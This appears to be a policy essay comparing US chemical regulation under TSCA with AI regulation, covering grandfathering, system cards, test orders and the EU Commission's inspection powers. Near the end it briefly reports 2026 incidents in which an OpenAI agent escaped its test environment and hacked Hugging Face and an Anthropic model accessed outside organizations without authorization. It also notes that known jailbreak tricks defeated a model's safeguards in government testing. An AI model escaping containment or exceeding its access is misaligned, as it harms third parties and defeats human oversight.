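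For AI, the same ambiguity could matter more, because people often discover what a model can do only after its release. Suppose a developer released a model in 2025, and in 2027 somebody finds a way to make it produce working attacks on water-treatment plants by prompting it differently. The model has not changed, so the ability would probably not be new under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. A legislature that wants such a discovery to trigger a review should say so in the statute, rather than leave a court to choose between dictionary definitions.

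### The EU's transition rules for AI

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of the Act's other dates in July 2026 but not this one. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown from the end of that month, still lists the 2027 deadline.

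Developers of older models also get some leniency on past training. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they need not retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" material, where this cannot be done for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such gap. This is reasonable, since a company cannot go back and keep records that no law required at the time. The leniency does not excuse developers of models with systemic risk from testing them for dangerous abilities, which they can still do as long as they have the weights.

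The Act is far more lenient toward older "high-risk" systems, which are AI products for sensitive purposes, such as software that ranks job applicants. It applies to a system already on the market only if the system's design changes significantly after the high-risk rules begin. The Omnibus kept this exemption and postponed the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules now begin on August 2, 2028. Under the Omnibus, the exemption covers a whole "type and model", so once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling others of the same design "without any additional obligations". Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, August 2, 2030. The Act's outright bans apply to both old and new systems.

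A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version indefinitely, while a rival that launches a better tool in January 2028 has to meet the full requirements. This is the same bias the chemical inventory created, and the postponement made it worse because every stand-alone system launched in the extra 16 months is also exempt.

### When does a changed model become a new one?

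Under the Commission's guidelines, whether a changed model counts as a new one depends on who changes it. Anything the original developer does to the model after the large initial training run, before or after release, leaves it the same model. If someone else modifies it, it counts as a new model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual test is the one-third rule on computing power.

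A third of the original model's training compute is a lot. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵, which is the Act's threshold for a model with systemic risk. A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original has systemic risk. Anyone who exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission and take on the upper-tier duties, although the Commission's *General FAQ* says that the documentation need cover only the modification. The Commission accepts that few modifications qualify today. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

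Chemical law treats a slightly altered molecule as a new substance, and its maker must file a notice even if it behaves almost exactly like the old one. The Commission's approach has the opposite fault, because a developer could keep training a model from July 2025 for two more years, make it far more capable, and still benefit from the transition period for older models. After August 2027, the Commission's broad definition of a model helps the regulator more, because the developer of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing it throughout its life, however often it changes.

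A deadline does little about a model whose weights are already public, because the copies can't be recalled. Under the Act, a model is open source only if its licence lets people modify and share it, so the developer of such a model has given up legal as well as physical control. Regulators can still pursue companies that sell services based on the model, but to influence who can obtain it, they have to examine it before release.

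### Exempt, set a deadline or wait for a change

| Rule | Older products it covers | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA (1976) | About 62,000 chemicals | Nothing automatic; the EPA has to justify a test rule, a restriction or a significant new use rule |
| EU, general-purpose models | Models on the market before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Systems on the market before the new rules begin in 2027 or 2028 | A significant design change; for public authorities, also August 2, 2030 |
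| EU, marking of AI-generated content | Systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| California, report on each model | Models released before January 1, 2026 | A substantial modification |

Inhance's case shows why older products deserve some protection. For four decades the company had relied on a process that nobody had forbidden, and it had no warning that a rule aimed at other industries would apply to it. An exemption also helps regulators, because an agency that has to examine every product in its first year will examine most of them badly.

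Supporters of grandfathering can also point out that an old product has a record of use, which a new one lacks. The record is good evidence about harms that are quick, common and easy to trace, but much weaker evidence about other harms. Inhance's process ran for almost forty years before anyone noticed that it made PFAS. If millions of people have used an AI model for a year, its developer will know a lot about how it handles homework and office email, but may know very little about what a few skilled attackers could do with it, especially if they have kept quiet.

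The main argument against grandfathering is that a product does not become safer because it was on sale before a certain date. An exemption also discourages a company from testing its product, since it has little to gain and may find a reason for the government to restrict the product.

For these reasons, a permanent exemption is hard to defend unless the old products will soon disappear. A deadline gives companies time to prepare and lets the regulator spread out the work, but it also gives companies time to lobby for a later one. The Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules, took effect six days before they were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to a decision that technical standards were ready. The EU's Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates. That was probably wise, since a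 conditional deadline can slip without anyone voting to move it.

Deadlines also differ in what happens when they pass. Liebler describes how the EU's chemicals law sets registration deadlines for existing chemicals and gives the most worrying ones a "sunset date", after which they must leave the market unless the government has authorized them. By contrast, a developer that misses the August 2027 deadline for AI models breaks the law, but the model stays available until the developer withdraws it or the Commission acts.

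Reviewing existing products only when they change saves effort by limiting review to products whose risks may have shifted. But someone has to notice the change. GAO found that the production and uses of new chemicals could change substantially after the EPA reviewed them, yet the EPA wrote significant new use rules for only a small percentage of these chemicals. A badly chosen trigger for review can also discourage improvements. If a significant redesign ends a hiring tool's exemption, its maker has a reason not to fix a known fault. For AI models, a better trigger would be a marked increase in the model's capabilities or the discovery of a dangerous one, with an exception for changes that only strengthen safeguards.

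### Does fast turnover solve the problem?

A chemical can stay in use for generations, while developers replace their leading AI models within months or a few years. A model released in July 2025 will be two years old when the EU's deadline arrives, and its developer may have withdrawn it by then. Grandfathering is therefore a smaller problem for models that run only on the developer's computers than it was for chemicals. The case for a long exemption is also weaker, because customers who expect to change models every year or so have less to lose from a deadline.

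Some old models will last much longer. Public weights stay in circulation, and businesses that have built a product around one version may keep it, since changing it means testing the product again. An old model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen can still do so after a better one appears, and people may make it more capable by connecting it to new tools.

Because models are replaced quickly, a strict review also falls on the newest model while customers keep using older ones that never had to pass it. When GPT-5.6 waited about two weeks for federal approval in the summer of 2026, customers presumably kept using its predecessors, which OpenAI had released without a federal review. A two-week delay does little harm, but a year-long one could keep people on models with weaker safeguards than the one under review.

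Older models may also end up setting the standard for new ones. A developer can argue that its new model adds little risk because people can already get similar help from models on the market. This is a fair argument if someone has measured what the older models can do. A regulator that exempts older models from most of the paperwork should still test the most widely used ones so it can check such comparisons itself.

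## What can a reviewer conclude from a filing with little data?

A regulator that exempts older products still has to judge new ones, often with little evidence. Under the 1976 chemicals law, most companies sent the EPA no test results with a premanufacture notice, and the agency normally had 90 days to decide whether the chemical was dangerous. Its scientists therefore predicted the effects of a new chemical from those of similar ones. AI developers publish much longer documents, but outsiders can check only parts of them. Some developers also argue from similarity, saying that a new model is no more dangerous than the last.

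### One notice, day by day

Suppose a company filed a notice in 1996 for a new ink solvent. It had to describe the chemical's structure, how it would make the solvent, how much it expected to produce, what customers would use it for and how many workers might come into contact with it. It also had to submit any test data it held, but it had run no tests, so it attached none.

EPA's manual for companies, *The Premanufacture Notification (PMN) Review Process*, describes what happened next. On day 1, staff checked the paperwork and the fee. On day 2, a chemist checked the solvent's structure and looked for earlier filings on the same substance. Certain polymers that the EPA had learned to treat as low-risk left the review at this point. Between days 8 and 12, chemists discussed the solvent at a meeting that typically covered 10 to 30 cases. About a day later, a team of chemists, biologists and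 toxicologists predicted the solvent's effects on people and wildlife, while other staff estimated how much of it would reach them.

EPA made the main decision between days 15 and 20, at what it called the focus meeting. According to EPA's *New Chemicals Program Meetings and Review Process*, staff could drop the case, negotiate limits with the company, ban the chemical until tests were done, or order a more detailed review. EPA told GAO that only about 20% of notices went to a detailed review.

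If the EPA dropped the solvent from review, it generally did not tell the company, which waited out the 90 days and then started production. The company did the same if the review period ended without a decision, though the EPA could extend the period to 180 days under certain conditions. Once production started, the EPA could no longer use its special powers over new chemicals to control the solvent. Any later demand for tests or limits had to meet the heavier burden that the Act set for existing chemicals, so a missed deadline made the solvent harder to control for as long as it stayed on sale.

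The company could file without tests because the Act required only existing data. The European Community, by contrast, required a set of specified tests, and more as production grew, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* (1983), a study for Congress.

Charles Auer, who ran the EPA office in charge of chemicals, defended the American approach in an interview for *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation* (Black, 2005). He said the data the EPA would want would cost about $250,000 per new chemical, and argued that paying this before knowing whether anyone would buy the product could discourage companies from developing better chemicals. His argument is stronger because American companies filed their notices before manufacture, while European companies filed before marketing, when they presumably knew more about demand.

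### How little the notices contained

In 2005, GAO reported EPA estimates that most notices included no test data and only about 15% included health or safety data. Earlier counts were higher. The Office of Technology Assessment examined 740 notices from the programme's first years and found toxicity data in about half. An EPA table covering about 5,500 notices from 1979 to 1985 shows toxicity data in 44%, and the agency wrote in its 1996 manual that the amount of data had not changed significantly. Companies may have tested less by 2005, or the EPA may have counted different things.

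The tests that companies did submit mostly concerned immediate harm. Of the 1979–1985 notices, 38% included a test for poisoning by mouth, but only 13% included a test for genetic mutations. Reviewers still knew least about the slow effects that had worried the White House council in 1971.

GAO also reported an EPA estimate that about 95% of notices contained some information that the company claimed as confidential. The claim might cover the whole chemical identity or only a sales forecast. EPA reviewers could read everything, but the public, state officials and foreign governments generally could not. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. The agency picked the claims it thought least justified, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about the rest. The chemical industry's main trade association replied that frequent claims only showed companies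 using a protection Congress had intended for them (Bergeson, 2005, *GAO Recommends TSCA Improvements, and a Senate Bill Responds with a Proposal*). Secrecy clearly hindered safety work in one way, because the EPA could not share confidential data with foreign governments that were trying to check and improve the same methods of prediction.

### Predicting from similar chemicals

The EPA uses structure-activity analysis, in which reviewers look for already-tested chemicals with a similar molecular structure. They ask whether the new chemical shares the feature that made a tested chemical harmful, and whether some difference, such as a molecule too large to pass through skin, makes the harm less likely. For some properties, they use equations fitted to earlier test results. They then assign a level of concern, from low to high. The method is still in use, and EPA's *PMN Review Process*, a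 web page updated in June 2026, lists the structure-activity team among the steps of the review.

The most thorough check that GAO described was a joint study by EPA and the European Commission, *U.S. EPA/EC Joint Project on the Evaluation of (Quantitative) Structure Activity Relationships* (EPA, 1993). European companies had already submitted test results for 144 new chemicals. EPA scientists used their own method to predict the hazards of the same chemicals, and the two sides compared the predictions with the test results. The table gives the study's results for six effects, rounded to whole percentages.

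| Effect | Prediction matched the test | Predicted too little harm | Predicted too much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from repeated doses | 57% | 29% | 13% |
| Immediate poisoning by mouth | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Skin allergy | 84% | 14% | 3% |
| Skin irritation | 82% | 6% | 13% |
| Genetic mutation | 87% | 4% | 10% |
| Immediate poisoning of fish | 82% | 7% | 11% |

Some of the scores are high partly because most of the chemicals were harmless by these measures. A reviewer who assumed that no chemical caused skin allergies would have been right 80% of the time. The EPA was right 84% of the time but missed 19 of the 28 chemicals that did cause allergies. However, the agency did not normally try to predict allergies, irritation or immediate poisoning, and did so only for the study.

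Predictions about repeated doses are a better test of the method, because the EPA considered them especially important. The EPA rated 100 chemicals as low concern, and European tests put 15 of them (15%) at moderate concern or higher. Of the 43 chemicals that the EPA rated above low, tests also put 15 (35%) at moderate or higher. A reviewer could use such a method to decide which chemicals to test first, but a "low" prediction was weak evidence that a chemical was safe. European authorities had classified eight of the chemicals as dangerous because of repeated exposure, and the EPA had rated six of those eight as low concern.

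EPA officials told GAO that their models used cautious assumptions and were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a dangerous chemical. The joint study supports this for skin irritation and toxicity to fish, but found the opposite for repeated doses. With all the health effects combined, the EPA's level of concern was too low for 19% of the chemicals and too high for 4%.

Some evidence favors the EPA. For 66 of the chemicals, its scientists raised concerns about cancer, birth defects and other effects that the European tests did not cover, and nobody could say whether those were false alarms. Most of the misses were also small. The sample contained more drugs and pesticides than the EPA usually saw, which may have hurt its performance, and GAO did not assess the study's reliability. GAO also cited a 2001 study by PPG Industries, a chemical company, in which predictions about polymers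 were highly accurate for trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for algae growth.

The Europeans decided to keep most of their tests, partly because the EPA's method depended on the judgment of experts who had worked together for years. Twelve national authorities could not reproduce that judgment, and a company that disagreed with it would have had trouble finding out how the experts had reached it.

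### Why companies preferred not to know

A duty to hand over existing data gives a company a reason not to create any. Suppose the solvent maker thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a $250,000 study would show liver damage. If the study shows damage, the company has to give the result to the EPA and will probably face limits. Otherwise, the company gets permission to sell, which it would probably have got without the study. GAO noted that companies had no incentive to run tests that could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

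In other settings where companies are required to produce results, a reviewer can treat silence as bad news, since a company with good results would show them. Without that requirement, a company that never ran the study can truthfully report that it has nothing to disclose.

A company has more reason to test a chemical if the EPA already suspects it, because a good result might persuade the agency to lift or avoid a restriction. Even so, by 2005 companies had withdrawn more than 1,600 of the 32,000 chemicals submitted for review. EPA officials said that companies often withdrew a chemical when the agency asked for tests and the market for the product was uncertain.

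Too little testing also made the EPA's predictions worse. After a review, a company had to report evidence of a substantial risk, but it generally did not have to submit results showing that a chemical was harmless. Agency officials told GAO that such results would have helped them improve their models.

A notice could also go out of date, because the EPA judged exposure from the company's forecasts and the company did not have to keep to them. A solvent maker that forecast five tonnes a year for sealed printing machines could later sell 500 tonnes for household sprays without telling the agency. GAO (1984) warned that the EPA's decision generally covered only the manufacture and use described in the notice. By 2005 the EPA had closed this gap with a significant new use rule for only about 570 of the 32,000 chemicals.

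### AI system cards as filings

A system card, which a developer publishes with a new AI model, describes the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards it added. California's SB 53 lets a developer use the card as its required report. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and state the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them and how much outside evaluators were involved in the assessments.

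A system card usually contains much more evidence of danger or safety than a premanufacture notice did. A reader can compare the tests in it with those the developer promised in its safety framework, and the scores with those of earlier models. Once the model is public, outsiders can also repeat some of the tests, whereas repeating tests on a chemical required a laboratory and several months.

Other parts are hard to check. Suppose a card reports that a model answered 30% of private questions about growing pathogens. The reader can't see the questions, and may not know how many attempts the model had, whether it could use search tools, or whether the testers had switched off its safeguards. A low score may mean the model lacks the ability or the testers did not bring it out, just as a rat study may find no harm because the dose was too low. The reader also can't tell whether the developer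 ran other tests and left them out.

OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 remained below the "critical" level in the company's framework. An outsider can look up what "critical" means, but can't judge whether the statement is true without knowing how hard the testers tried to get the models to reach that level.

SB 53 allows developers to redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Some redactions are sensible, since a detailed account of a successful pathogen test could be dangerous. But SB 53 does not require a developer to send the redacted passages to any official, whereas EPA reviewers could read the parts of a notice that a company kept from the public.

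The law also sets no minimum time for testing. The report is due only on the day of release, so a reader who finds a serious gap may be too late to affect the decision.

AI companies have less incentive to avoid testing than chemical makers did, but some incentive remains. The Californian and EU rules require some tests, but they give a company little reason to look for a danger its framework does not mention. If it finds one, it may have to delay the release or explain why it went ahead.

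### Is it enough to resemble the last model?

A developer can also cite a new model's similarity to an older one as a reason to do less testing. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. It explained in an addendum to the previous model's system card that its policy required a full risk assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition but ran some tests anyway.

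A reviewer can sometimes reasonably judge a new model from evidence about similar ones, as the EPA does with chemicals. If a developer has tested a model thoroughly and then makes a small change, the old results are good evidence about the new version. The Office of Technology Assessment found that toxicity data mattered less for a chemical that closely resembled well-known ones and were critical for an unusual one. The inference is weaker for frontier models, because they have the fewest well-understood models to compare them with.

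The argument also depends on which older model the developer chooses for comparison. Suppose each of four releases has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. Together they amount to a fivefold increase, but a developer that always compared a new model with the last release would never reach the fourfold increase that requires a full assessment. Anthropic's policy avoided this by using the last fully assessed model as the baseline.

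A reviewer also can't learn anything from similarity about a danger that nobody looked for in the older model. In the joint study, the EPA rated six chemicals as low concern for mutations, but tests showed otherwise. The EPA had seen nothing suspicious in their structures and had no data on similar chemicals that caused mutations. If a developer never tested its previous model for the ability to manipulate people, showing that the new model is similar leaves that risk just as uncertain.

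A new model can also be more dangerous than an older one with the same scores. It may have weaker safeguards, or the developer may have connected it to email and payment accounts that the older one could not reach. A developer who claims that the two models are similar should therefore compare their safeguards and tools as well as their abilities.

### Clear it, refuse it, limit it or wait

A reviewer whose filing has little data can clear the product, refuse it, allow it with limits, or pause the review deadline until more data arrive. Clearing it makes sense if the product closely resembles something well tested and few people will be exposed to it. Otherwise, a reviewer who clears it is treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

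Outright refusal prevents harm from a dangerous product, but it also blocks harmless products whose makers could have shown they were harmless if asked for the right test. Refusal is easier to justify when the harm would be severe and permanent, and when the company has already had a fair chance to produce the data.

The EPA often chose limits, and by 2005 it had issued orders for more than 1,200 new chemicals. Some orders required protective measures for workers until data arrived, and others required toxicity tests once production reached a certain volume. In 1984, the EPA let companies sell four chemicals for metalworking fluids but banned adding nitrites to the fluids, because the mixture would form a substance that caused cancer in laboratory animals. Limits let a company earn money while it gathered evidence, and with the volume trigger, it paid for tests only if the product succeeded.

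For AI, a regulator could let a developer offer a model to a few thousand vetted users, with logging, while the developer finished a study of whether the model helps amateurs grow pathogens. Similarly, a small group of approved partners could use GPT-5.6 before the public could. But such limits need enforcement, and GAO found in 1984 that the EPA was doing few inspections of new chemicals. The limits also work only while the developer controls access, so they can't contain a model whose weights are public.

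Stopping the clock makes the company that can supply the missing data bear the delay, so it no longer gains by not testing. The EPA could extend a review only to 180 days, which was too short because some of the relevant tests took over a year. But a longer pause has drawbacks too. In a later GAO review of the new-chemicals programme, 16 of 19 industry representatives said they had experienced delays. Manufacturers said one effect was to give existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. A year's pause would be worse for an AI developer, whose model might be obsolete by the end of it.

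Many tests of AI models take days or weeks, so a pause can be short if the regulator specifies at the start which results would end it. A pause is usually better than a limited release for a model with public weights, but a hosted model can often be released with limits while the tests continue.

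## Why could the regulator not order the missing tests?

If the notice for a new chemical contained too little data, the EPA could hold the chemical back until its maker supplied more. But the 62,000 older chemicals were already on sale and needed no approval. To get data on those, the EPA had to use section 4 of the 1976 Act, which let it make companies test a chemical at their own expense, but only after making several findings about it.

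### Evidence of risk, to get evidence of risk

To require tests, the EPA had to find that existing data were too limited to predict a chemical's effects and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. It also had to make either a risk finding or an exposure finding. The risk finding was that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". The exposure finding was that companies made the chemical in substantial quantities, and that either it entered the environment in substantial quantities or many people might be exposed to it.

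The risk finding looks circular. A chemical's risk depends on how toxic it is and how much of it reaches people, and an agency that already knew the toxicity would hardly need to test for it. Section 4 uses the word "may" because the House committee that worked on the bill saw this problem. The committee wrote that if the EPA could show that a chemical did present an unreasonable risk, "regulatory action to protect against the risk, not additional testing, is called for".

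The courts had to decide how much suspicion "may" requires. The leading case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid that factories use to make other industrial products. The EPA had animal studies suggesting that the acid, or chemicals like it, damaged the liver and caused malformations in fetuses. About 400 workers handled the acid, and the EPA thought they might spill it on their skin. The manufacturers replied with a survey showing that workers wore gloves. They argued that the EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not and to rebut their survey with direct evidence of skin contact.

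The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments. Chief Judge Wald (1988) held in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* that the EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting an unreasonable risk, and could infer exposure from how people worked with the chemical. The EPA still bore the burden of persuasion, but the standard of proof was well below "more likely than not".

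So the EPA could sometimes order tests, but only if it already had some grounds for suspicion. It had them for 2-ethylhexanoic acid because somebody had already tested the acid and its chemical relatives. A chemical that nobody had studied and that resembled nothing well known gave the agency no such grounds. As Richard Denison explains in *A near-sisyphusian task*, a blog post for the EDF, the agency could rarely make the risk finding because it lacked the data that testing would provide.

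### Exposure without suspicion

The exposure finding offered a way to order tests without evidence that a chemical was toxic. If millions of people come into contact with a substance, someone should find out what it does to them.

Cumene looked like an ideal candidate for a test order. American companies produced about 3.3 billion pounds of it in 1984, mostly to make two other chemicals, and some 13.5 million people lived near the plants. The EPA estimated that the plants leaked three million pounds a year into the air, while the industry estimated 844,000 pounds in its study. The EPA first proposed to base the order on findings of both risk and exposure. It dropped the risk finding after the industry submitted reassuring test results, and ordered the remaining tests based on the exposure finding alone.

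In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1990), Judge Garwood accepted the EPA's estimate and agreed that the agency did not have to show any sign of toxicity. But he sent the rule back because the EPA had never explained what made a quantity "substantial". In 1981 the agency had said it would decide case by case until it had more experience, and it had published no standard since.

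The EPA eventually set numerical thresholds. According to Denison, production was "substantial" if it reached a million pounds a year, and exposure was substantial if it affected 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the general public. The EPA then had to document that a chemical met these thresholds, but it seldom knew who was exposed to what. Before it could propose a test rule, it often had to issue one rule to make companies report exposure and another to make them hand over unpublished studies. Industry representatives told GAO that these powers were adequate, but EPA officials called the process slow, costly and inefficient.

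Suppose that companies make 400,000 pounds a year of a glue softener, that 600 workers breathe its vapour, and that nobody has studied it or any similar chemical. The EPA has no grounds to suspect a risk, and the softener falls below the exposure thresholds, so the EPA probably cannot order a test. Its power to order one depends on someone else having tested first. If a university then finds kidney damage in rats that inhaled a close relative of the softener, the EPA can make the risk finding that allows it to order a test.

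### Two to ten years for a rule

EPA officials told GAO that a test rule took between two and ten years to finalize. In 2013 GAO reported that rules took three to five years, and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to carry out the tests. In 1994 EPA officials had estimated that each rule cost the agency between about $68,500 and $234,000. The upper figure is close to the $250,000 that the EPA's Charles Auer gave as the price of basic data on a new chemical, so the EPA could spend nearly as much on requiring tests as a company would spend on running them.

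Circularity explains only part of this delay. Denison notes that the EPA based nearly all its test rules on the exposure finding, which required no evidence of harm, and those rules were also slow. For each rule, the EPA had to publish a proposal, take comments, analyse the economic effects and get clearance from the White House budget office. Companies could then ask a court whether substantial evidence supported the rule. A legislature that drops the demand for evidence of risk but keeps this procedure will still wait years for its data. In 2016 Congress let the EPA require tests by order instead of by rule.

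From 1979 the EPA tried to avoid the procedure by negotiating voluntary testing agreements with companies, but in 1984 a federal court in New York ruled that it could not use them for chemicals that a committee of government scientists had singled out for testing. The court reasoned that by negotiating for tests, the EPA had shown that it thought them necessary, and the Act then required it to start writing a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. In 1986 the EPA switched to a more formal kind of agreement. Testing under these agreements usually began within a year, but the companies had to consent to them.

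By 2005 the EPA had issued test rules for 185 chemicals and made formal agreements for about 60. It had decided not to require tests for another 250, in some cases because someone had since supplied the data. The often-quoted figure of "fewer than 200" therefore understates what the EPA achieved, but together these chemicals make up less than 1% of the 62,000.

### The High Production Volume Challenge

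In 1998 the EPA checked the public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities of more than a million pounds a year. It looked for the six basic kinds of data that governments had agreed were the minimum for a first screening. Only about 7% of the chemicals had all six, and 43% had none.

That year the EPA, the EDF and two industry associations launched the High Production Volume Challenge, which asked companies to "sponsor" about 2,800 of these chemicals. Sponsors gathered what was known about a chemical's physical properties and its health and environmental effects, published a plan for filling the gaps, and were to submit a complete set of data by the end of 2004. Because the programme was voluntary, the EPA did not have to make any findings.

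The EPA's *Basic Information*, an archived web page about the programme, calls it a success and counts more than 2,200 sponsored chemicals. Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, gave the industry a D. The two verdicts differ partly because the EPA counted promises, apparently including some for chemicals outside the original list, while Denison also counted what companies had delivered.

| Original list of 2,782 chemicals, July 2007 | Number |
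|---|---|
| Exempted or removed, mostly because production had fallen | 425 |
| Sponsored by foreign governments | 193 |
| Sponsored by companies, final data submitted | 959 |
| Sponsored by companies, final data still missing | 940 |
| "Orphans" that nobody sponsored | 265 |

Denison's organization had helped to found the programme and was disappointed in it, but his figures also show that it worked much better than compulsion. In nine years companies had volunteered final data on 959 chemicals, while test rules had reached only 16 of the orphans, the chemicals that nobody sponsored. The EPA had promised to order tests on all the orphans. It proposed a rule for 37 of them in 2000, but by 2006 it could make the necessary findings for only 17, and it later dropped one of those. A second rule, around the start of 2011, brought the total to 30. A company that ignored the Challenge therefore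 ran little risk of being ordered to test.

The quality of the data was also uneven. Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the data points and filled many of the others with estimates based on similar chemicals. In 83% of the submissions that the EPA or the EDF reviewed, at least one of them thought more testing was or might be needed. The EPA could tell a sponsor this, but could not make it do the testing.

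Even a complete set of data was not enough to judge a chemical's risk. The Challenge deliberately left out uses and exposure, partly to avoid long arguments, and its tests covered mostly short-term harm. The EPA could use the results to choose which chemicals to examine next, but it still had to show an unreasonable risk before restricting one, as GAO told the Senate in 2006. In 2012 the EPA named 83 chemicals for full risk assessments, and GAO's *Toxic Substances* (2013) found that the EPA lacked toxicity and exposure data for 58 of them.

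Companies submitted over 8,100 previously unpublished studies. Much of the missing evidence was therefore already in their files, and a regulator able to ask for it would have learned a great deal without ordering any experiments.

### What Brussels can demand from AI developers

The European Commission can ask for the missing tests. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to use three powers over the developers of general-purpose models, set out in Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act.

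| Article | What the Commission may do | What it must establish first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand a developer's documentation and any further information | That it needs the information to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model and even its source code | That the information it has gathered is insufficient; or, for a model with systemic risk, that it is investigating such risks |
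| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | That the measure is necessary and appropriate; to order a reduction in risk, also a serious and well-founded concern arising from an evaluation |

Article 91 lets the Commission request information from a developer without suspecting a problem. The Commission must state its purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers.

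Article 92 comes closest to section 4, but the two differ mainly in how they treat missing information. Under the chemicals law, the EPA could issue a test rule only if it showed risk or exposure as well as a lack of data. Under Article 92, the Commission may examine a model if the developer's answers leave it unable to tell whether the developer has met its duties, though it must first consult a board of national representatives. It can also investigate the dangers of an upper-tier model directly, with or without an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

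The Commission needs real evidence only when it orders a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. This requirement is sensible because the Commission can use its other two powers to collect the evidence.

Once the EPA had made its findings, companies had to run the tests and pay for them. The Commission may have to do the testing itself under Article 92, which requires skilled staff, computing power and good tests. Article 91 covers documents and information, and it is doubtful whether the Commission could use it to make a developer run a new experiment. This matters less for upper-tier models, because the Act separately requires their developers to test them, and a developer with no results would be breaking the law.

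The Commission must also know enough to ask the right question, and the model must fall under the Act. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. But it must first know that the model exists.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their stricter duties. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

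That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, says the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information about the incidents after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One possible reason is that the Act regulates models on the EU market, and a developer may be testing a model it has not yet released.

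On September 11, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a recall in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. An open letter from three civil society groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow up these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. It also called for the capacity to verify what developers say about themselves.

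Four months is too short to judge the Commission's powers. They have already worked much faster than section 4, under which the EPA needed at least two years to order anything. But the Commission has so far received only the companies' own accounts, and it has not publicly tested whether a developer would give the Commission's evaluators access to a model.

### Testing by invitation

Government testers in the United States and Britain have examined models before release for longer than the EU has, but they rely on the developers' consent. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement and has no legal power to demand access to them.

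That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. Publicly known tricks defeated the built-in safeguards in most of the American institute's attempts. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their report in November.

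Neither institute could have delayed the release or required the company to provide more time, its internal test results or a version of the model without safeguards.

Voluntary testing avoids the circularity described in section 4, since officials need no evidence before they look. But they need an invitation, which gives them a reason to keep developers happy, because a company that dislikes a harsh report can give them less access to its next model. The High Production Volume Challenge, which was also voluntary, produced data quickly from willing companies and almost none from the rest. About a tenth of the chemicals on its list went without a sponsor. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a single refusal would leave a larger gap, and a company that expected bad results would have the most reason to refuse.

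Whether officials get the tests therefore depends largely on what they can do when a company refuses. The EPA could threaten only a rule requiring tests, which might arrive five years later. In the summer of 2026, the US government had a faster threat, an export ban, but a ban is a crude way to obtain a test result because it cuts off customers whether or not the model is dangerous. The EU's AI Act targets the refusal directly by allowing fines for companies that deny access.

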